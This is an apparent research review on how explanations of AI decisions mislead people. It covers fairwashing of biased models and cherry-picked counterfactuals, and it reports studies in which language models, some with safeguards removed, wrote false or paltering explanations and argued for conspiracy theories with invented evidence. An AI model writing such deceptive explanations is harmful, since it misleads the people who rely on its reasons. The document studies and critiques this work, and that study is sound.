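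If L(E, B) were 1%, ε_R 2% and ε_A 1%, the left side would be 6%. A reader who tolerates 6% disagreement could therefore be misled. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a larger total doesn't rule out a misleading explanation.

### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether people judge a model by the factors in its explanation. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts had released on bail, and asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use or ignore. The students most often said it should ignore race and gender, and most often said it should use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

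The researchers built a model that used race and gender and ignored both expected factors. They produced three explanations of it. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, assigned at random, and answered a yes-or-no question about whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
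|---|---|---|
| The model itself, which used race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the expected factors | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these factors | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the expected factors but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

All three explanations had nearly the same fidelity, so fidelity can't explain the differences in trust. Adding the expected factors didn't increase trust when the explanation still included race and gender. In their written reasons, the students also focused mainly on whether those two appeared. The researchers had warned everyone beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most students still trusted the model when race and gender were missing.

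The four groups had only about ten people each, 41 in total, so a single answer moves a group's percentage by roughly ten points. The difference between 70% and 88% could be due to one or two students, but the difference between 10% and 70% is harder to dismiss. The yes-or-no question also doesn't distinguish a reluctant yes from an enthusiastic one, or show whether a judge would follow the model in a particular case.

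The students had to judge the model from the explanation, and the misleading versions contained no information about race or gender, so their judgments weren't careless.

In a follow-up, the other six students in the pool could ask questions about the model, such as how it made predictions for defendants of different races. The software answered that question with rules organised around race. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and the software's answers were accurate, which a lender with something to hide might not allow. Still, the result suggests that whether people trust a model depends partly on who chooses what the explanation covers.

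### Choosing among true explanations

The misleading bail rules gave a false picture of which factors the model used, but a selective explanation can be entirely true.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income minus debt is at least 20,000. It refuses an applicant with an income of 30,000 and debts of 20,000, because the difference is only 10,000. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she earned 10,000 more, if she owed 10,000 less, or if she earned 5,000 more and owed 5,000 less, since each change brings the difference to 20,000. It can choose the explanation that suits its business, and she has no reason to suspect that there were others. For example, it can show her the one about debt if it sells a debt-management plan, or the one about income if it owns a training company.

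The same freedom can hide discrimination. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary loan model that uses income, gender and years worked. The model refuses Alice a loan. Bob, who provides the explanations, tells her she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. But the model would also have accepted her the first time if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change the fewest facts, and by that rule he should have given her the one about gender.

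Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if another one ranks above it under the procedure that the provider is supposed to follow. The definition is clear, but an outsider will struggle to apply it, because the provider can look at the candidates first and announce a ranking rule afterwards. They illustrate this with a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. In this example, the model would accept her in either of these cases, among others:

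| Change needed | Facts changed | Distance from her real details |
|---|---|---|
| Earn €28,000 and be a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| Earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

If the explanations are ranked by the number of facts they change, the one about gender comes first. If they are ranked by distance, with every fact put on a scale from 0 to 1, the other one comes first. Both rules are standard, so a lender that wanted to avoid mentioning gender could adopt the distance rule and appear to have followed it all along.

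The researchers also tried to catch a cheating provider, using American census data. The provider avoided any explanation that would change a person's sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the provider's code and knew how it claimed to rank explanations. When the provider claimed to rank them by distance, checking ten people exposed the cheating. When it claimed to prefer explanations that changed the fewest facts, checking the first ten people did not expose it, because many explanations tied for first place. Among 100 people, 8 had an explanation that clearly broke the rule.

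An auditor with less information has a harder job, because many explanation programs involve random choices and even honest runs differ. When Hinns and colleagues compared runs that avoided the sensitive facts with runs that could use any fact, the restricted runs changed fewer facts on average in 25 of 100 comparisons. An auditor looking for suspiciously poor explanations would therefore often find that the dishonest ones looked better. Hinns and colleagues conclude that it makes more sense to set the procedure in advance and make it reproducible than to look for cheating later.

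A fixed procedure for choosing explanations helps only if it picks the right kind. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience. The model would also have accepted him if he were white, but the extra year is the smallest change under the employer's measure. An employer that reported the smallest change would be following its rule, but Kenji would never learn the fact that gives him grounds to challenge the decision. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on that fact whether or not it is the smallest change, because any measure of "smallest" is open to dispute.

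They trace the difficulty to two purposes that explanations serve. One is to advise people on how to succeed next time, which requires mentioning things they can change, such as savings or experience. The other is to provide evidence of discrimination, which usually concerns things they can't easily change, such as race, gender or age. A lender that gives only practical advice may seem considerate, but its explanations will never show that gender affected the result.

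Giving people every relevant explanation is a difficult fix, because some explanations involve changing several characteristics at once. A model might reject a black woman who would also have been rejected as a white woman or as a black man, but accepted as a white man. Checking race and gender separately would miss this. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, an auditor would have 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

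Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. The recipient chooses what to ask, as in the six-person follow-up to the bail experiment, but she still has to think of the right question. If the model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, asking what would happen if only her race were different won't reveal the bias.

Explanations can introduce discrimination even when the model has none. Goethals and colleagues describe a provider that gives favoured groups advice they can act on and others advice they can't. The lender in the example could apply its 20,000 rule equally to everyone but tell younger applicants to owe less and pensioners to earn more. A young applicant might pay off a car loan early, while a pensioner can do little to raise her income. A regulator who tested only the lender's decisions would not detect this discrimination.

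### When explanation methods disagree

The lender's rule is simple enough that anyone who knows it can list the alternatives. Most models are more complicated, and the standard methods for explaining them often give different reasons for the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and studied how data scientists deal with it.

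Of 25 data scientists interviewed at American technology and finance companies, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One remembered two explanations of the same prediction that disagreed about whether bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

Most of the interviewees looked at the five to ten factors at the top of each list, so Krishna and colleagues measured how far those overlapped. For two explanations and a chosen list length k:

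feature agreement = number of factors in both top-k lists ÷ k

If two lists of five share three factors, the score is 0.6. Other measures recorded whether the shared factors came in the same order and pushed the decision in the same direction. Disagreement was common in tests of six methods on four datasets.

The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. If honest developers choose explanations by habit, a dishonest operator who chooses the most flattering one won't stand out.

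Goethals and colleagues point out that a provider can switch explanation methods, change a method's settings, or, if the method involves chance, rerun it until it gives a convenient result. Switching between a factor list and a counterfactual from one customer to the next might attract attention because the format changes, whereas changing the settings leaves the format the same.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that SHAP can still rank different factors at the top when run repeatedly on the same model and the same person. This happened across several datasets and types of model, even when the model was highly confident in its prediction. Some common measures of stability did not detect this because they compare the sizes of the scores, which can stay similar while the order at the top changes. The order matters more than the sizes to a refused applicant, because she usually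 sees only the top few reasons.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This may spare an honest developer some confusion, but agreement doesn't show that the methods are right. An operator that can adjust how much the methods agree may also be able to influence which explanation they agree on.

More troublingly, researchers have shown that an operator can make attribution tools, which produce these factor lists, return innocuous reasons for a biased model.

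### Fairwashing

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "fairwashing" for promoting the false impression that a model is fair. They asked whether a company under investigation could find a simple set of rules that imitated its unfair model but looked much fairer.

Researchers measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often they get a favourable prediction. Their test model predicted which people in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000 a year, and its gap between men and women was 13 percentage points. A computer search then produced many short lists of rules that gave mostly the same predictions as the model but were fairer. The best list matched the model on 90.8% of people and had a gap of 5.8 points. When the researchers ranked the factors by their influence on the outputs, gender was second for the real model and last for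 the rule list. A company could present those rules to an auditor as a summary of how its model works.

The result was weaker on data about reoffending in Florida. The chosen rules cut the gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8, but they matched the model on only 74.8% of people. An auditor who compared the rules with the model would find that they disagreed on about one person in four.

Single decisions were easier to explain with rules that looked fair. The researchers looked at 2,634 women in the census data who had received an unfavourable prediction and were in parts of the data where the model treated men and women differently. For every one of them, the search found rules that gave the same result as the model but treated men and women with similar details equally. Such rules are easy to find because they have to match the model on only one decision, but an individual applicant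 has no other decisions to check them against.

The 2019 results suggested that an auditor might catch a company by testing its explanation on new people, because the rules matched the model's decisions slightly less well outside the group they were made for. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested this on four datasets and found that the explanations matched about as well on new people. The explanations also worked for other models trained on the same task. A company could therefore update its model and keep its flattering explanation, and an auditor looking for a sudden drop in the match might find none.

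In these experiments, explanations at least 50% less unfair than the model still had high fidelity:

| Dataset | Gap between groups in the real models | Fidelity of the fairer explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Income (census) | 16–17 points | above 92% |
| Bank marketing | 9–10 points | above 96% |
| Reoffending | 24–28 points | above 81% |
| Credit card default | 2–3 points | above 90% |

The credit card models had little unfairness to hide by this measure, which makes their result less alarming. Fidelity was lowest on the reoffending data, where the gap was widest. High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. If a lender refuses 90% of applicants, the rule "refuse everyone" matches its decisions 90% of the time and treats every group alike. Nobody would accept that rule as an explanation, but it shows that an explanation can have 90% fidelity and still be wrong about every approval, which is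 where favouritism would show up.

The 2021 paper suggests checking how widely unfairness varies among the explanations that match a model about equally well. If some look fair and others look biased, a fair-looking explanation from the company is weak evidence that the model is fair.

More recent work is mixed on whether auditors can catch a manipulated explanation. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a quality score for explanations and tests it on a replica of a known attack that hides a model's use of a protected characteristic. The score always ranked the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. But the researchers knew which factor drove the model, and an operator who knew about the score could try to design around it. Hinns and colleagues review detection methods and conclude that fairwashing cannot be completely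 eliminated in general.

### Do explanations work between opponents?

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) draws a broader conclusion from weaknesses like these. It calls a context cooperative when everyone wants the most informative explanation, as when a developer debugs her own model or a company builds a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. In these contexts, having several explanations to compare can be useful. A refused applicant and her bank are in an adversarial context, because she may use the explanation to challenge the bank and the bank would prefer that she couldn't.

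They argue that no mathematical test shows which method addresses the right question, because a complex model has no single true reason for its output. The bank also chooses the method, its settings, the model and the data that some methods use for comparison. It can therefore steer the explanation without breaking any rule.

Several small experiments show how much choice a system's owner can have over explanations. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, researchers found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every individual. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions but could have quite different explanations even where they agreed. When the researchers switched from one type of credit model to another, fewer than half of the counterfactuals they had generated for a typical person still held. A bank with two equally accurate models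 could choose between them partly for the explanations they produce.

An outside examiner, such as a regulator, can't tell whether the explanation has anything to do with the model unless she can run test cases on it. If she can, Bordt and colleagues say she should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on data she has chosen herself.

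There may be 100 true ways to complete the sentence "you would have got the loan if...", but the question "would the bank have approved this woman if she were a man and nothing else changed?" still has a definite answer. Bordt and colleagues show that it's a mistake to let the bank choose the question. On that point, their advice to examiners is close to Huang and Grote's proposal for applicants.

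Their advice also helps the examiner more than the applicant, who has one letter and no access to the model. Huang and Grote consider counterfactual explanations an inefficient way to find simple mistakes, such as the wrong income on her file. A bank that wanted to help her could just list the information it used.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical defence. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which keeps the model secret but prevents the bank from swapping it for another later. Each explanation comes with a mathematical proof that the bank ran an agreed version of LIME on the committed model. The applicant's side contributes to the random numbers that LIME uses, so the bank can't rerun LIME until it gets a result it likes. Producing a proof took up to about a minute and a half and checking one took about 0.12 seconds, but the neural networks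 tested were tiny.

This would rule out several of the options that Bordt and colleagues describe. But the proof shows only that the bank followed the agreed steps. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop a bank from training a biased model to produce innocuous explanations. Preventing that would also require the bank to prove how it trained the model.

Another answer is to use a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. If the lender publishes its rule that income minus debt must be at least 20,000, the applicant can see that she could qualify by earning more or owing less. Goethals and colleagues favour such models where the stakes are high. Bordt and colleagues expect them to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this between parties with opposing interests. A short public rule can still discriminate, for example by using postcode, but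 people can see which factors it uses.

Testing decisions directly can also mislead if the company supplies the data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines how companies can doctor the sample they give a regulator so that their decisions look fairer. Statistical checks caught some methods easily but missed others on three of the datasets. On one dataset, a company could avoid detection when it handed over 10% of its records, but not 20%. Examiners therefore have good reason to collect their own data, or to ask for large samples when they can't.

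## False explanations that people instruct language models to write

A lender that wants to mislead applicants with a factor list or a counterfactual has to choose from what the method produces. Someone using a language model can instead pick a conclusion and then ask for reasons to support it. Within seconds, the model will write a fluent, specific paragraph in favour of Loan A, Loan B or no loan, and it can also respond if the borrower objects that five years seems a long time to be in debt.

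People could always write false justifications, but doing it well took time and some knowledge of the subject. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can produce such justifications in bulk with far less money and effort.

### Early evidence from everyday questions

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) gave three models 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday matters. For each question, the models had to defend an answer only slightly worse than the correct one. One question was what a government sometimes has too much of, and GPT-3.5 argued for "trouble".

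Crowd workers rated how convincing the wrong answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after they read the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53. Explanations by an early version of Claude raised it from 3.66 to 3.72, and GPT-3.5's raised it from 3.74 to 3.84.

These results don't show that GPT-4 was the most persuasive. The workers judged the same wrong answers in all three cases, so their ratings before reading the explanations should have been similar, but they ranged from 2.96 to 3.74. That spread is wider than the effect of any of the explanations. The workers also agreed poorly with one another.

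The study is more useful for its account of how the explanations misled people. The workers rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, so most apparently noticed little that was false. An automated analysis found that about 70% of the explanations of everyday questions presented facts selectively.

Another common technique was to change the question. In a separate task, GPT-4 had to defend a wrong label for the relation between two sentences. One described two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, and the other said only that two boys were throwing pebbles into water. The shorter sentence follows from the longer one, but GPT-4 had to argue that it neither followed from it nor contradicted it. GPT-4 wrote that the shorter sentence was accurate but not comprehensive, which is true but irrelevant to whether it follows.

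Ajwani and colleagues found that the models' safeguards did little to stop them from writing false explanations. They argued that no safeguard inside a model could fully prevent this, because writing honest explanations requires the same abilities. Any good explanation, for example, leaves out minor facts and sometimes restates the question. Later work with newer models gives some reason to doubt their conclusion about safeguards, at least for claims that are well known to be false.

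### How much an explanation adds to a false label

Some people will believe an AI system that calls a false headline true, even if it gives no reason. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, a 2024 preprint by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, therefore compares false labels accompanied by explanations with false labels alone. Each of 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback, and could then change the rating. Of these participants, 289 saw only a label, "true" or "false", and the other 300 also saw an explanation. The feedback was wrong about half the time.

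One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The false explanation supported the headline by describing a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh.

The averages below follow from the regression in the 2025 paper.

| Feedback from the AI | Rating of false headlines | Rating of true headlines |
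|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| False label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| False label with false explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Without explanations, a false label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points compared with a correct label. When both labels came with explanations, the difference was 1.03, so the explanations added 0.32. For true headlines, a false label lowered belief by 1.01 points, and false explanations lowered it by another 0.40. The paper's text overstates these two falls as 1.72 and 0.72, which are actually interaction terms that measure how much the effect differs between true and false headlines.

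On these figures, roughly 70% of the effect came from the label alone. People who saw only false labels still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones, but adding false explanations led people to rate the false headlines higher. Both averages were below the midpoint of 3, so readers, on average, doubted both kinds of headline.

The table compares false feedback with correct feedback, which also changes people's minds. False explanations lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points relative to people's own ratings before any feedback.

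Danry and colleagues also conclude that false explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading them. They suggest that novelty may be responsible, as it is for false news. A simpler possibility is that people had more room to change their ratings when the explanation was false. Someone who already thinks a headline is false has little reason to change her rating when an honest explanation agrees with her, whereas a false explanation contradicts her and could move her rating a long way. To separate the two possibilities, researchers would have to compare the effects of honest and false explanations on people who disagreed with the AI to the same degree before reading them.

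The effect of explanations also didn't extend to general knowledge. When another 610 people rated trivia statements in the same way, false labels changed their beliefs even more than they had changed beliefs about headlines, but adding explanations had no significant further effect. People may simply take the AI's word for an isolated fact. The trivia results need some caution, because an example in the preprint lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The mistake may be only in the example, or the experiment may have scored some correct beliefs as errors.

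### Logic, knowledge and reflection

Danry and colleagues checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the AI's label would follow if the explanation were true. For example, a bus tour about abortion wouldn't show that anyone had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", so an explanation that cited only the tour would be invalid. Invalid false explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones did, but validity made no detectable difference for true headlines. This may be because it's easier to make people doubt something than believe it, and an irrelevant but troubling fact can be enough to raise a doubt.

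The researchers take the result as a reason to teach logical reasoning. That might help people reject an invalid argument, but not a valid one with a false premise. For example, "Loan B has no fees and the lower rate, so it costs less per year" is valid reasoning even if Loan B's rate is actually higher, so a borrower has to check the rate to find the error.

People who described themselves as knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines when the AI gave a false explanation. The researchers suggest that overconfidence was the cause. But people rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so the explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable, as in the studies of the illusion of explanatory depth. An objective test of knowledge beforehand would distinguish between these two possibilities.

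Cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning one's first answer, gave no detectable protection, but the measure was coarse because each person answered only three test questions. People with more general trust in AI were more susceptible to false labels, but adding explanations did not have a larger effect on them.

The explanations came from GPT-3, which is now several generations old, and weren't typical of its output. The researchers generated five honest and five false explanations for each of 40 headlines, ranked them with software, and checked the facts and logic by hand. They ended up with one of each kind for 28 headlines. They point out that a person running a disinformation campaign would probably select explanations too. But that person would be unlikely to keep the invalid ones, which the researchers kept in order to study them. The experiment could therefore overstate the effect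 of unselected GPT-3 text and understate what a determined person could achieve, especially with a better model.

### Trust in right and wrong answers

Fan and colleagues used a more recent model, Meta's Llama 3.3, to test the adversarial explanation attacks they had described, which change only the reasons given for a wrong answer. They showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. People rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

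In one example, the question was what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI answered that the epiglottis, a flap at the root of the tongue, does this by moving upward. It compared the epiglottis to a lid that covers the airway and cited a well-known physiology textbook. The comparison is fair, but the answer is false because the epiglottis folds down.

The researchers' main measure is the trust miscalibration gap. For a question q and a style of explanation s, it is:

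ΔT(q, s) = average of T(u, q, e_A(q, s)) − average of T(u, q, e_B(q))

T is the trust score that a person u gives, e_A is the adversarial explanation, e_B is the ordinary one, and both averages are over people. If the adversarial explanation scores 4.8 and the ordinary one 4.5, the gap is 0.3. The name can mislead, because a gap of zero is already a bad result when e_A supports a wrong answer, since readers who could tell right answers from wrong ones would produce a large negative gap.

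| Reason people gave for their rating | Share of ratings of wrong answers | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Their own knowledge | 19.9% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Their attitude to AI | 14.4% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the top row. When people relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. The difference was 0.06 on a seven-point scale and was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.18, so any difference among these ratings was probably small. The lack of significance alone wouldn't show this, because a small or noisy study can miss a real effect.

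The bigger problem is that the top row excludes ratings from people who said they relied on their own knowledge. For example, a nurse who knows that the epiglottis folds down might give the wrong answer a 2 and say that she relied on her own knowledge, which would remove her rating from that row. The remaining ratings come disproportionately from people who had no way of spotting the mistake, so it isn't surprising that they scored right and wrong answers alike. Across all ratings, people trusted wrong answers about 0.37 points less than right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, though not much.

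The experiment also can't show how much of the trust came from the explanations, because no participant saw a wrong answer without one. Danry and colleagues included that comparison and found that the label accounted for most of the effect. Fan and colleagues define the attack as one that holds the answer fixed, but in their experiment the answer changed along with the explanation.

Participants also didn't have to make a decision. The survey asked how much they trusted the explanation, and a person can find an explanation fairly trustworthy but still choose another answer or look it up. The average of 4.53 is only just above the middle of the scale, and it doesn't show how many people would have got the question wrong, let alone how many would have signed a loan agreement. On the other hand, three quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than most people experience with a chatbot, and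 trust declined slightly over the session. People might be less guarded with an assistant that is usually right.

### Which false explanations people trusted

Fan and colleagues varied the evidence, tone, reasoning and layout of the explanations. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every field. A neutral tone generally did better than flattery or sympathy, especially on technical questions. The two combinations with the largest gaps, 0.91 and 0.86, both paired citations with a neutral tone. The researchers conclude that false explanations work best when they resemble expert communication.

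That conclusion is plausible, but the ranking of combinations is shaky. There were more than a hundred possible combinations and about 8,200 ratings, so each combination could have only a few dozen ratings. Combinations that used equations fill all ten of the lowest places and five of the ten highest, a pattern that chance could easily produce but that would be unlikely to come from a real effect of equations. The broad results for citations and tone rest on more data.

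Difficulty and subject made a larger difference:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

People caught many of the errors on easy questions. On hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, as they also did in medicine and business. This fits the evidence that explanations help only when readers can verify the answer. Readers can check a short logic problem by working through it, but they have to look up how the epiglottis moves.

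It is harder to say why people would trust wrong answers *more*. The explanations may be persuasive. But exam writers also design wrong options to attract people with partial knowledge, so on a hard medical question the wrong option may look more natural than the right one even without an explanation. Showing some people the answers alone would have distinguished these possibilities.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

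These readers saw a short explanation and couldn't reply to it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) let people argue back in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. They rated the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation. Only those who started between 25 and 75 took part, so their belief had room to move both ways. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

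These conversations included more than explanations, but they consisted largely of reasons. In the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model made about a dozen checkable claims per conversation. Except where the researchers asked for accuracy, they allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
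|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

With standard GPT-4o, arguments for the conspiracy theories changed people's beliefs about as much as arguments against them. Removing the safeguards made no significant difference, because the standard model already argued for the theories in 97% of conversations. One person's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

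True arguments did produce large shifts in belief more often. In the experiment with the modified GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. False arguments more often produced small shifts. But people liked the model better when it promoted the theory. They rated its arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose slightly more.

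The 2026 models had larger effects than GPT-4o, but they also wrote about twice as much per conversation and were tested on different participants. More fabrication didn't obviously make a model more persuasive, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. Claude's claims were false much less often than Gemini's or Grok's, yet Claude raised belief the most.

People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between age and the size of the change, but Fan and colleagues found that their youngest participants were the worst at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The two studies measured different things, so neither result rules out the other, but together they are weak evidence that young people are especially vulnerable.

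Unlike Danry and colleagues, these experiments didn't test a label without an explanation, so they can't show how much a bare assertion from the AI would have achieved. However, the experiment with the 2026 models came closer to measuring behaviour, because people also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it.

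Arguments against the theories cut the share of people who would publicly support them by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments in favour raised it by less than 9 points with every model, and none of those increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. If so, false explanations change what people say in public less than they change belief or trust. That caution would not protect someone making a private decision, such as taking out a loan, because nobody else would be there to object.

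### Corrections

After each conversation in favour of a theory, Costello and colleagues told people that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the experiment with the modified model, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started, compared with 3.2 points below in the experiment with the standard model. The person who had become 99% sure about chemtrails was 10% sure after the correction.

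This is good evidence that the false beliefs could be corrected, but the conditions for correcting them were close to ideal. The correction came immediately, from a system that had the full transcript and the original instructions, and it addressed the exact claims each person had read. The researchers measured belief straight afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the correction lasted. Outside an experiment, the borrower would first have to find out that someone had misled her.

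### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was arguing for or against a conspiracy theory. Its ability to promote the theories fell by roughly two thirds, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The researchers fixed the design before collecting data but didn't preregister this experiment separately, and they call its results exploratory.

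Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of the standard version.

The model created false impressions mostly with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. A model can stress suggestive facts, leave out the context, or place two true claims side by side so that they imply a false conclusion. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points with the modified GPT-4o, 11.5 with the standard version and 5.1 with the version told to be accurate.

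Checking an explanation claim by claim would therefore miss much deception. Every sentence in a selective explanation would pass, including "Loan B costs $101 less each month." A checker would have to determine whether the facts support the conclusion and which relevant facts are missing, which is much harder to automate.

An operator who wants false explanations will leave out the accuracy instruction. The developer can protect users from such an operator only by building something similar into the model, where the operator can't remove it.

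### A model that mostly wouldn't do it

Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 suggest that developers can make models resist instructions to mislead people. Costello and colleagues told it to argue for a conspiracy theory and allowed it to invent evidence, the same instructions they gave Claude, Gemini and Grok. It argued for the theory in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against it in 62.5%, and openly declined in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Among the people it was told to convince, belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

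This result counts against Ajwani and colleagues' view that safeguards inside a model can't stop it from writing false explanations on instruction. GPT-5.2 could still select facts and write confidently, since it did both when arguing against the theories. The three other models were also among the most capable available at the time, yet they argued for the theories in 88 to 97% of conversations, so capability alone doesn't produce GPT-5.2's restraint. The experiment doesn't show which part of its training did.

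Conspiracy theories are also an unusually easy test, because they are famous and widely rebutted online, so a model can easily recognise them. A model has much less evidence that something is wrong when an operator asks it to explain why one of two ordinary loans is the better choice, or to defend the second-best answer to an everyday question. Wu and colleagues' tests of sponsored recommendations are a reason for caution, because GPT-5.1, the version just before GPT-5.2, usually went along with harmful offers.

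## Steering purchases and other choices through the reasons given

The explanation can make the borrower more likely to take Loan B even if the loan site lists both offers with the correct terms and lets her choose either.

Designers of recommender systems, the software that suggests films, products or hotels, have long treated steering people's choices through explanations as a legitimate goal. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) cites a widely used list by Tintarev and Masthoff of seven aims for explanations. An explanation can show why the system recommended something (transparency), let users correct the system's assumptions about them (scrutability), build trust, help people choose well (effectiveness) or quickly (efficiency), make the system pleasant to use (satisfaction), or convince people to take the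 recommended item (persuasiveness).

These aims can conflict. An explanation that convinces a viewer to watch a film she ends up disliking is persuasive but not effective. An unfaithful explanation can also be persuasive without being transparent.

### A true fact in different wordings

Halimeh and colleagues tested how much the wording of an explanation can change a choice. In two online experiments, 262 people chose an instant coffee and 267 chose a hotel in Vienna. Each person first said which features mattered most, such as a dark roast or a swimming pool. Software then offered four options that matched those preferences about equally well. Two of the options had an environmental advantage, such as recyclable packaging for a coffee or an official certificate for a hotel. Participants saw no prices, ratings or real brand names.

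Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation for each option. One group read only about how the options matched their preferences. The other three groups also read about the environmental advantage of the greener options.

| Environmental content | Example for a hotel | Chose a greener option |
|---|---|---|
| None | Facilities and location only | 51% |
| Plain fact | "It is also recommended for its Green Key certification." | 54% |
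| Benefit | The certificate means the hotel reduces environmental harm and helps preserve the planet | 69% |
| Social norm | Many guests booking in the area chose this hotel for its certificate | 67% |

Two of the four options were greener, so people choosing at random would have picked one 50% of the time. The plain fact made almost no difference. Describing its benefit or saying that other people cared about it raised the share of greener choices by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the results were similar for coffee and hotels. The effect of saying that other people cared is less certain. It multiplied the odds of a greener choice by 1.75 compared with the plain fact, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.05 to 2.93, where 1 means no effect.

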